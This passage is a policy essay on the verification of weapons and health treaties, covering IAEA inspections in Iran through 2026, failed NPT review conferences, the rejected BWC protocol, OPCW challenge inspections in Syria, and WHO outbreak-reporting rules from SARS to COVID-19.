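On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A preliminary deal to end the war followed in June. Grossi said any Iranian pledge not to build a bomb would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). He indicated that his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under the preliminary deal, but Tehran said they could come only after a final deal, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's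 *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). There was still no final deal in December. According to CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*, President Donald Trump said on 1 December that he was no longer looking for one, and he intended to keep up a naval blockade of Iran's ports.

The Board meanwhile took fifteen months to report its own finding. The IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. The four Western sponsors of the eventual resolution explained in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the Board had put this off at successive meetings to give Iran time. It referred Iran on 9 September 2026, as Gauquelin and Zappei reported in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council was then responsible for the next step, but its members could not agree on a chair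 for its sanctions committee. Baruch had wanted to fix penalties in advance to avoid this kind of delay.

Inspectors returned to some undamaged facilities after the strikes of 2025, but the attacks of February 2026 stopped their work again. Between then and November 2026, they entered only the Bushehr nuclear power station. According to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material. This does not mean that the agency has evidence of a bomb programme.

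### What the strikes achieved

The strikes seriously damaged Iran's enrichment industry. Iranian officials say the country has stopped enriching uranium because of the destruction at Natanz and Fordow, its main enrichment sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Grossi told the Security Council on 28 October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no work to repair or rebuild any damaged facility since June 2025, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reported.

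The uranium probably survived. In February 2026 the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of the 60 per cent stockpile was intact, according to ThePrint, and diplomats said that much of it had been in tunnels at Isfahan that seemed to have escaped destruction. Uranium at that level needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade, so a small hidden plant could finish the work. Nobody outside Iran knows whether it has the centrifuges for such a plant, because in February 2021 inspectors lost access to the workshops that make them. Grossi's reassurance about the damaged sites cannot extend to a plant whose location he does not know.

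Iran may have at least one enrichment plant that international inspectors have never visited. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* that Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, but the bombing began that day and the visit never took place. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any uranium. Iran says the plant was also attacked.

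Before the strikes, inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, but they have verified none of it since. The IAEA also lists thirteen declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not damage. Since the 2026 war began, inspectors have visited only Bushehr, which accounts for three of them. Damage from 2025 cannot explain why Iran has kept the other ten closed. The danger of further attack does not fully explain it either, because Iran admitted inspectors to Bushehr even though that site had been attacked in 2026.

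Iran gives other reasons. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says the IAEA cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn strikes on the same sites, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). A deputy foreign minister suggested that the agency probably wanted to learn how well American weapons had worked. Iran has an obvious interest in hiding its uranium, so its stated reasons deserve some skepticism. But the worry about targeting is reasonable, as it was for the Soviet Union in 1946, because a precise report on what had survived would help anyone planning another attack.

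Defenders of the strikes can reply that inspections had mostly documented the growth of Iran's stockpile. The IAEA had spent six years asking about undeclared sites without getting credible answers, and no seal or camera could have stopped Iran from enriching further. If the aim was to delay an Iranian bomb, bombing the enrichment plants may well have done so. But it is hard to know how long the delay will last, because the best way to measure it was to inspect the enrichment sites, and those inspections ended with the strikes.

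Earlier attacks give mixed evidence on whether force can stop a nuclear programme. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret, and Syria did not rebuild it. Syria's programme depended on that one building, whereas Iran has dispersed sites, trained staff and a stock of uranium that it can move. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more people and money into its nuclear work and hid it better. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the attack had strengthened the leadership's determination to get a bomb.

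Force helped to disarm Iraq after 1991 by putting inspectors on the ground with the right to search everywhere. The inspectors had the backing of all five permanent members of the Security Council, at least at first, and of sanctions that nearly every country applied. The Security Council did not authorise the attacks on Iran, which have led to no comparable settlement. IAEA member states had already resolved that an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter.

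### The incentive to leave the treaty

The strikes have also strengthened the case in Tehran for leaving the NPT. Members of parliament had registered ten proposals for withdrawal by October 2026, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. The hardline Paydari Front party argued that recent wars proved Iran needed nuclear weapons to deter attack, according to Khatiri's *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026). On 23 November, the chairman of the parliament's security committee said parliament could pass an exit law very quickly if the leadership decided to leave, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*.

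Events of the past quarter-century give this argument some support. The United States invaded Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, but has not attacked North Korea since it tested one. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government in 2011. A government that fears attack could conclude that abandoning a weapons programme partway is more dangerous than completing it.

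But trying to finish a bomb would also be dangerous. Iran's enemies cited its stockpile as one reason for attacking it, and they might attack again if it gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea could deter an attack with conventional artillery while it built its first bomb, but Iran's missiles and allies have failed to deter two attacks. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the Iranian parliament's security committee, warned that leaving the treaty would look like a move towards nuclear weapons and could turn other countries against Iran. Russia, whose support Iran needs at the UN, does not want it to leave.

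At the start of November, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran was still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and upheld its commitments. The IAEA would dispute that Iran upholds them. Iran has found that, for now, it can keep inspectors out of nearly all its sites without giving the three months' notice required to leave the treaty formally.

### Five arsenals and the failed conference of 2026

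The Paydari Front also objected that the NPT allows some countries to have the bomb and forbids it to others. Many governments with no interest in a bomb make the same complaint. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites a Stockholm research institute's figures that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian. New START, the last treaty limiting those two arsenals, expired in February 2026. Article VI of the NPT requires good-faith negotiations on disarmament but sets no deadline, and the IAEA does not check whether the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty are disarming.

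Supporters of the treaty reply that nuclear weapons have spread much less than people once expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them before joining the NPT, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

The treaty is not the only reason so few states have nuclear weapons. American protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less need for a bomb, and American pressure helped to stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Kennedy's forecast may also have been too pessimistic. But the treaty probably helped, since a state that gives up the bomb wants some assurance that its neighbours are doing the same, and inspections provide it. Most parties have never given the IAEA cause to find them non-compliant. The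 three cases here are the treaty's failures, so they provide little evidence of how it works elsewhere.

This success is only partly relevant to existential risk. Each new nuclear state creates another way for a regional war to start, but only the United States and Russia have enough weapons for the much larger war that might threaten humanity's survival. The treaty's inspectors have no power over either arsenal.

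The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review it about every five years and adopt a final document only by consensus. The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 failed to produce one, as did those of 2015 and 2022. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward for adoption.

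According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The dispute over Iran drew attention away from this effort. The language they weakened or deleted included criticism of expanding arsenals and a call for a successor to New START. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned afterwards that the nuclear powers were wrong to assume other states would keep their side of the bargain regardless.

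The failure to agree on a final document did not change anyone's legal obligations, and the document would have added few new ones. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) argues that review conferences are the wrong place to judge a current crisis, because a body that needs consensus will almost certainly deadlock when members demand that it take sides in a war. The next conference is due in 2031.

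## Biological and chemical weapons: a treaty without inspectors and a treaty with them

The treaties against biological and chemical weapons apply the same ban to every party, so they avoid the complaint that has damaged the nuclear treaty, which is that it privileges five states. The two differ mainly in verification. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate, while the Biological Weapons Convention has none.

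The biological weapons treaty, which has no inspectors, covers the greater danger. Poison gas kills people near the place of release and then disperses, so it could hardly threaten humanity as a whole. A contagious germ multiplies as it spreads, so even a small release of an engineered one could cause a global catastrophe. Experts disagree about whether it could cause extinction. The chemical weapons treaty matters here mainly as evidence of how much inspection can achieve.

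### A ban that depends on intent

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has almost 190 parties. They promise never to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types or in quantities that medical, protective or other peaceful purposes do not justify. The ban depends on intent because the same materials can serve peaceful or hostile purposes. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) notes that a laboratory can use the same equipment and processes to make a medicine or a weapon, so an observer cannot immediately tell which it is making.

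The Biological Weapons Convention leaves verification to its parties, as Ward (2004) explains in *The BWC Protocol*. A government that suspects another of a violation can consult it under Article V or ask the Security Council to investigate under Article VI, though any permanent member can veto the investigation.

No state used Article VI until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for an inquiry. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten Security Council members abstained. The proposal had too few votes to pass even without a veto, and most governments had good reason to disbelieve the accusation, which Fluegel describes as part of a disinformation campaign. But a permanent member could veto an inquiry even if the accusation against it were true.

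### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the Convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official text. It had been preparing for germ warfare for decades. SIPRI's *Chemical and Biological Arms Control* dates its test site on Vozrozhdenie Island, in the Aral Sea, to 1936. Soviet leaders signed the treaty in 1972 and then greatly expanded their germ warfare programme. From about 1973 they hid much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines.

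The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said its scientists had prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war, and that the army kept tonnes of smallpox virus. Outsiders cannot check all his figures. The Soviet Union had proposed the worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox, and the virus became a more effective weapon after the campaign succeeded and countries stopped vaccinating.

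In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the plant, but they had no right to visit it, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the Security Council. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed, and Russia agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States. The visits ended within a few years, and Western experts never got into the main military laboratories.

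Several Soviet scientists later said they had believed the United States was cheating too, although it had ended its programme in 1969. Inspectors might have weakened this belief, and they would have had an obvious place to look after the Sverdlovsk outbreak. But the Soviet government would probably not have joined a treaty that let them in, since it had refused foreign inspection in other arms talks.

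### The protocol that the United States rejected

News of the Soviet programme, and of a smaller one in Iraq, persuaded governments to reconsider verification. They began negotiating an addition to the Convention, known as the protocol, in January 1995. The chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, released a compromise text of 210 pages in March 2001. According to the Arms Control Association, it combined three measures:

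- **Declarations.** Each state would list the sites and activities that could most easily serve a weapons programme, including biodefence work.
- **Visits.** Inspectors would visit declared sites chosen at random. They could also visit a site to settle doubts about a declaration, or about a failure to declare it. Arms Control Association's *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed* notes that inspectors could impose this kind of visit if consultations failed and the state did not offer one.
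- **Investigations.** A party could ask for an inquiry into a suspected violation.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said no changes could fix it. His main argument was that it would not catch states that cheated. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) estimated that the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and said their number and locations kept changing. A chemical weapons plant needs special equipment to handle corrosive poisons, so inspectors can recognise an undeclared one, but almost any biological facility of a reasonable size could do some weapons work.

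If a country had 10,000 relevant sites and inspectors visited 100 of them at random each year, each site would have a 1 per cent chance of a visit in any year and about a 10 per cent chance over ten years. The draft would have required states to declare only some of their sites, and an undeclared site would have had no chance of a random visit. Mahley added that most visits would take place in countries with large biological industries and little reason to cheat. He said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give useful and complete information.

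Mahley also objected that inspections could expose commercial and military secrets. The layout of a drug factory can reveal how a company makes its product cheaply, and its capacity can reveal how much the company expects to sell. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and he feared that inspectors would learn its secrets. That September, American journalists revealed that US agencies had secretly built a small germ plant from commercial equipment and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat. Inspectors could easily have mistaken this work for a weapons programme, but other governments could reply that outsiders should check exactly this kind of work.

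Supporters of the protocol wanted declarations that other governments could question and a right to ask for entry. They did not expect random visits to find a hidden weapon, but thought a state's refusal to let inspectors in would itself be informative. Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* quotes Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in Bill Clinton's White House, as saying that his administration would have "embraced" the protocol. Clinton's officials had accepted that the protocol could not verify compliance, but thought that more openness would still deter some violations. The United States later reviewed the question and again rejected this view, arguing that a binding system must give reasonable confidence that other states are keeping their main promises.

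The disagreement was about whether partial verification is better than none. Mahley's argument is strong for a small laboratory hidden among thousands, but weaker for a programme the size of the Soviet one, which needed large factories and caused a suspicious outbreak. Inspections might also force a state to keep a secret programme smaller, which would help even if inspectors never found it.

It is uncertain whether the protocol would have succeeded with American support. An official close to the talks told Whitehair and Brugger that the United States was the only country that did not support the text. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the American decision a huge mistake and wrote that more than 50 of about 55 negotiating states had accepted the text as a basis for agreement. But a state could accept the text as a basis for bargaining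 and still hold out for changes, and every state had to agree to the final version.

Ward argues that the talks would have deadlocked anyway. Russia had wanted to let states hold fixed quantities of germs without suspicion, and at first wanted only the Security Council to be able to order investigations of suspect sites. It also opposed inquiries into suspicious outbreaks and the use of evidence from defectors, which were how the West had learned about the Soviet programme. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted the protocol to weaken Western export controls on biological equipment. Ward's account of their motives is partly guesswork, but the proposals are on record. Because the United States rejected the protocol, these governments did not have to say whether they would accept inspection without such concessions.

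### How chemical inspection works

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. Each party declares any chemical weapons and the plants that made them, and destroys both while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. By July 2023, when the United States finished, the parties had destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemicals.

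States must also declare factories that make or use certain industrial chemicals, and inspectors visit a selection of them. A revised budget for 2027 provides for 241 of these routine inspections, according to the British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Like nuclear safeguards, routine visits work best at sites a government has chosen to declare.

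The Convention deals with undeclared places through challenge inspection, which works as follows:

1. Any party can name a site in another party's territory, explain its suspicion and ask the OPCW to inspect.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 members, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. This takes a three-quarters majority, and only on the ground that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accuser and the accused cannot take part in the decision. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead.
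3. The accused state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It must take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival, and they can monitor vehicles leaving it.
4. The state must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival, and they can stay for up to 84 hours, or longer if it agrees. It can cover equipment, remove papers and limit access to some rooms, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.
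5. The inspectors report to the Council, which considers whether the state has broken the treaty. The parties can suspend a violator's rights, recommend joint measures against it, and take a grave case to the Security Council.

Under this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless there are 31 votes in the OPCW's Council to stop it, whereas the Security Council must vote before it can act. States accepted this intrusion when they joined the Convention. However, a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A refusal would break the Convention, but it would still keep the inspectors out.

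No state had requested a challenge inspection by 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Governments have accused others of hiding chemical weapons, but a formal request is risky. The accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, and the accused has several days to clean up the site. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state will look innocent, and it can request an inspection in return. The threat of inspection may still deter cheating, though nobody can measure how much.

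### Syria joins under threat

Syria stayed outside the Convention until 2013. On 21 August that year, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States prepared to bomb the forces of President Bashar al-Assad. His government denied using the weapons. Russia, its ally, agreed with the United States on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Convention on 14 September. Syria did not claim that the American threat had made its consent void.

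Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*. Foreign ships had taken them out of the country by June 2014, during a civil war, and other countries then destroyed them under OPCW supervision. This was a considerable success because neither Assad nor the armed groups fighting him could use those chemicals again.

The success was incomplete because the declaration was false. Syria listed 26 locations, but the OPCW later had reason to suspect about 100 more, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria kept changing its answers when inspectors asked about the gaps. From 2021 it refused a visa to one of the OPCW's experts, and the consultations stalled. A special decision in 2013 had already given inspectors the right to enter any suspect site in Syria, but they needed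 the government's cooperation to use it, so a challenge inspection would have added little.

The attacks also continued. Syrian government forces dropped chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, on towns from 2014. They used sarin at Ltamenah in March 2017 and at Khan Shaykhun in April, where it killed more than 80 people. Unlike sarin, chlorine is needed to clean drinking water, so no inspectorate could remove it from the country.

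### Who could assign blame

At first the OPCW's investigators in Syria could report whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In August 2015 the Security Council, including Russia, unanimously set up a joint inquiry with the OPCW to name those responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun, and the Islamic State group for two sulphur mustard attacks.

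Russia vetoed an extension of the inquiry on 24 October 2017, two days before the finding on Khan Shaykhun, and blocked two more attempts in November, after which the inquiry closed. Russia complained that the investigators had never visited the town. This was a real weakness, but the town was in a war zone, and the investigators had laboratory results, witnesses and videos to rely on. In February 2017 Russia had also vetoed sanctions over the chlorine attacks, so better evidence would probably not have changed its vote.

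Other states bypassed the veto in June 2018, when the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW assign blame itself. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast, and no state could veto it. By January 2026 the team set up to do this had issued five reports naming the perpetrators in seven cases, according to Defence24. In 2021 the parties suspended some of Syria's rights in the OPCW, including its vote.

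These penalties had little effect on a government fighting to survive. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017, but chemical attacks continued. After one at Douma a year later, the United States struck again, this time with Britain and France. The Security Council authorized neither operation. Investigators have confirmed no large chemical attack since the 2018 strikes. The strikes may have deterred Assad, but he was also winning the war by then and had less need for the weapons.

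### What inspectors found after Assad

After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government invited the inspectors in. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some resembled the weapons used at Ghouta, Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, according to AWP's *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the finds a "momentous discovery" (Guldogan 2026, *UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy*).

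In August the OPCW confirmed that Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction there since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). The bombs were empty. Inspectors have settled only seven of the 26 questions they raised about Syria's declaration, and the other 19 may involve large quantities of chemicals. In early November they found what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). Syria says it has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

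The discoveries confirm what the inspectors had said for years, that the declaration was incomplete. Without the inspectors, governments would have had only the claims of hostile intelligence agencies, which had been badly wrong about Iraq. But the inspectors could not find the hidden weapons while Assad was in power, despite a treaty, a Security Council resolution and more than ten years of questions. They gained the access they needed only after the civil war ended his rule.

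Russia's conduct is a harder test, since it is a great power with a veto. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons. The British government says Russian agents used Novichok, a nerve agent, in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. A woman later died. Britain also told the OPCW's conference in November 2026 that Russian troops were using riot control agents in Ukraine, which the Convention allows police to use but forbids in war. Russia denies both charges. Britain wants the OPCW to identify those responsible in Ukraine, though it already blames Russia. An official finding might persuade undecided governments to support sanctions, but it could not compel Russia to stop.

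### Attempts to strengthen the biological treaty

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention returned to verification in December 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group must agree on its recommendations by consensus before a review conference in 2027. A draft report proposed creating another group to develop verification measures, some of which might be legally binding. The working group failed to finish its work in December 2025. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, the parties' annual meeting that month lasted one day because Russia blocked its agenda.

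After a session in August 2026, the working group had five negotiating days left. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports progress on a body to review new science, but continuing disagreement about exports. Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful uses, while others defend their sovereign authority to restrict sales that might help someone make a weapon. Sovereignty here protects a safeguard against proliferation, because a government can refuse to sell to a buyer it distrusts without proving its suspicions.

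The United States seemed to change its position on verification on 23 September 2025, when President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel. A year later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called for a binding protocol with effective verification (Interfax, 2026). Both governments now say they favour checking compliance, but neither has said it would open its own military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

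Little followed Trump's speech. American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva in December 2025, and its flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first question. The Trench reports that Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested using AI to help states fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for DNA. He said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but did not describe a system for doing so. The United States submitted no working paper. Software could help analysts choose which sites to ask about, but it would not give anyone the right to enter a laboratory, and Fluegel finds no expert who expects it to close the verification gap by itself.

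A separate UN procedure covers the use of biological weapons. Any member state can ask the secretary-general to investigate a suspected attack, and he can send a team without a Security Council vote, although the team needs the consent of the country it wants to visit. In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states called for a review of the procedure's rules, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). The rules date from 1990, before cheap genetic sequencing, which is a good technical reason to update them. A review would also give the Security Council's permanent members a chance to seek more control over investigations.

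The procedure is for suspected attacks, and the World Health Organization deals with natural outbreaks. An outbreak that might have come from a laboratory accident or a secret weapons programme does not clearly fall under either. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism under the UN secretary-general to investigate such cases. Its experts would start work before evidence disappeared and governments committed themselves to rival explanations. They could examine medical records, public information and the germ's genetic sequence. They could also visit the place where the outbreak began if its government agreed.

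A mechanism of this kind could have helped in a case like Sverdlovsk. Outside scientists who visited the city in the early 1990s mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant. This was strong evidence against the story about meat, but they obtained it 13 years after the outbreak, when the Soviet Union no longer existed. Remote analysis might give an answer sooner if enough data left the country. But a government with something to hide could withhold the data as well as refuse the visit.

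## Pandemics: outbreak reporting, virus samples and the 2025 agreement

A government that hides an outbreak can endanger every other country, whether the germ came from an animal, a laboratory accident or a weapon. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN agency that coordinates responses to epidemics, depends on governments to report outbreaks and cannot send a team into a country without its government's permission. The WHO's main rules are the International Health Regulations of 2005, which took effect in 2007 and bind nearly every state.

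Governments wrote these rules after an epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report it to WHO until February 2003. It spread to more than two dozen countries and killed nearly 800 people. The older Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and relied on governments to notify WHO of outbreaks.

### What a state must report

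Under WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), a government must assess any event on its territory that might threaten other countries. It asks four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

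If the answer to at least two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours, as WHO's *Reporting events* explains. Governments must always report a few diseases, including smallpox, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. After notifying WHO, the government must keep sending it what it knows, such as laboratory results and the number of deaths.

The 24-hour limit for notification starts when the government finishes its assessment, and an annex to the Regulations allows 48 hours to assess an urgent report. A local official who plays down the first cases can therefore delay notification for weeks without the national government missing a deadline.

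WHO can also act on unofficial reports, for example from doctors, journalists or other governments. It must first ask the state concerned to verify them, and the state must reply within 24 hours with whatever information it has. If the state turns down an offer of help, WHO may share the information it has with other governments when the danger is great enough. After consulting a committee of experts, the director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" even if the state objects.

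A declaration does not give WHO the authority to give states orders. The Regulations define its recommendations on matters like quarantine and travel as "non-binding advice". A state may take stricter measures than WHO recommends, but if these seriously disrupt travel or trade, it must explain its reasons, and WHO may ask it to reconsider.

The Regulations also set no penalty for a state that breaks them. States in a dispute must try to negotiate, and they go to arbitration only if both have agreed to it. A dispute between a state and WHO goes to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members. Penalties would be hard to design. *What if states don't listen?* points out that states can ignore WHO's guidance and still count on its help, because a virus that survives in one country can return to the others. Withholding vaccines or doctors from a country that had hidden an epidemic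 would harm its neighbours too.

Governments often punish countries that report outbreaks honestly. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and within days dozens of countries restricted flights from southern Africa, although WHO advised against blanket bans. The next government to find a new variant could reasonably expect similar restrictions.

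The Regulations have nearly universal membership partly because they bind states by default. Unlike an ordinary treaty, they apply to every WHO member that does not reject them within a fixed period, which was 18 months for the 2005 text.

### Indonesia and the bird flu samples

Indonesia tested these arrangements almost as soon as governments had agreed on them. Between July 2005 and December 2007 it reported 116 human cases of H5N1 bird flu, more than any other country, and about 94 of those patients (81 per cent) died. The true fatality rate was probably lower, because people with mild infections might never have seen a doctor. H5N1 spread poorly between people, but scientists feared that a mutation could make it spread more easily.

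By 2006, countries had been sending influenza samples free of charge to a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories for half a century. The laboratories used them to watch for dangerous mutations and choose strains for vaccines. Late that year, Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending H5N1 samples after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine.

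Supari argued that the exchange was unfair because poor countries gave their viruses away, companies turned them into vaccines, and rich countries bought the vaccines at prices Indonesia could not pay. In a pandemic, Indonesia might get none, since factories could supply only a fraction of the world's people and rich governments were already reserving doses. She cited the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognises states' sovereign rights over their biological resources.

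The American diplomat Richard Holbrooke and the journalist Laurie Garrett attacked this position in 2008 as "viral sovereignty". They had a strong point about the danger. Without recent samples, nobody abroad could tell whether the virus was becoming more contagious, and a vaccine based on an old strain might not protect Indonesians either. Supari weakened her case by suggesting that the United States might use the samples to make weapons. Yet it was doubtful whether Indonesia had broken the Regulations, which require states to share public health information but do not clearly mention virus samples.

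The next influenza pandemic supported her main complaint. When swine flu spread in 2009, rich countries had already contracted for most of the vaccine. WHO eventually sent 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, but deliveries began only in 2010, after the worst had passed in many places.

In May 2011 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries agreed to share samples of influenza viruses that might cause a pandemic. Vaccine makers that receive the samples sign contracts with WHO and choose from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10 per cent of their pandemic vaccine or reserving at least 10 per cent at affordable prices. Companies that use the sample-sharing network also pay towards its costs. The contracts legally bind the companies, although the Framework does not bind states. The Framework covers only influenza,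 and no influenza pandemic has occurred since its adoption to test whether the companies would keep their commitments.

*What if states don't listen?* lists Indonesia as an example of a state that would not cooperate. The government did refuse, but it also said what it wanted in return for cooperating, and other states eventually agreed to part of it.

### What China reported in the first weeks of COVID-19

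WHO's members asked for an independent review of the response to COVID-19. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the review, which was published in May 2021. It found failures both in China and in the many countries that had more warning.

Doctors in Wuhan, China, noticed an unusual pneumonia in December 2019. WHO learned of it on 31 December from a notice by the city's health authority and from disease-monitoring services, before China had formally reported it. WHO asked China for verification on 1 January and received details on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then, but its genome became public only on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it without official permission. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

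Short delays matter because epidemics grow exponentially. A week's delay multiplies cases by about five if they double every three days, and by a little more than two if they double every six.

WHO was slow as well. Its expert committee met on 22 January and could not agree, so the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency until 30 January. The panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria at the first meeting, and it blamed the Regulations for some of the delay. It proposed that WHO be free to publish information about an outbreak without the government's approval and to send investigators at short notice.

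Better reporting from China would have given governments more time, but many did not use what they had. The panel called February 2020 a lost month because most governments waited to see what would happen, even though they had received the strongest warning that the Regulations then provided.

### The search for the virus's origin

In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. China soon imposed tariffs of about 80 per cent on Australian barley and restricted other imports from Australia. It gave reasons unrelated to the inquiry, but other governments could see that calling for one might put their own trade at risk.

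The World Health Assembly asked WHO to investigate the origin of COVID-19, and WHO had to negotiate the terms with China. A joint team of 17 Chinese and 17 foreign experts began work in Wuhan in January 2021, more than a year after the first cases. Chinese scientists had already done most of the research. The foreign experts asked for the raw data on 174 early patients but received only summaries. The team called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely", but Tedros, WHO's director-general, said the possibility needed further investigation. That July, China rejected a plan for a second phase that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

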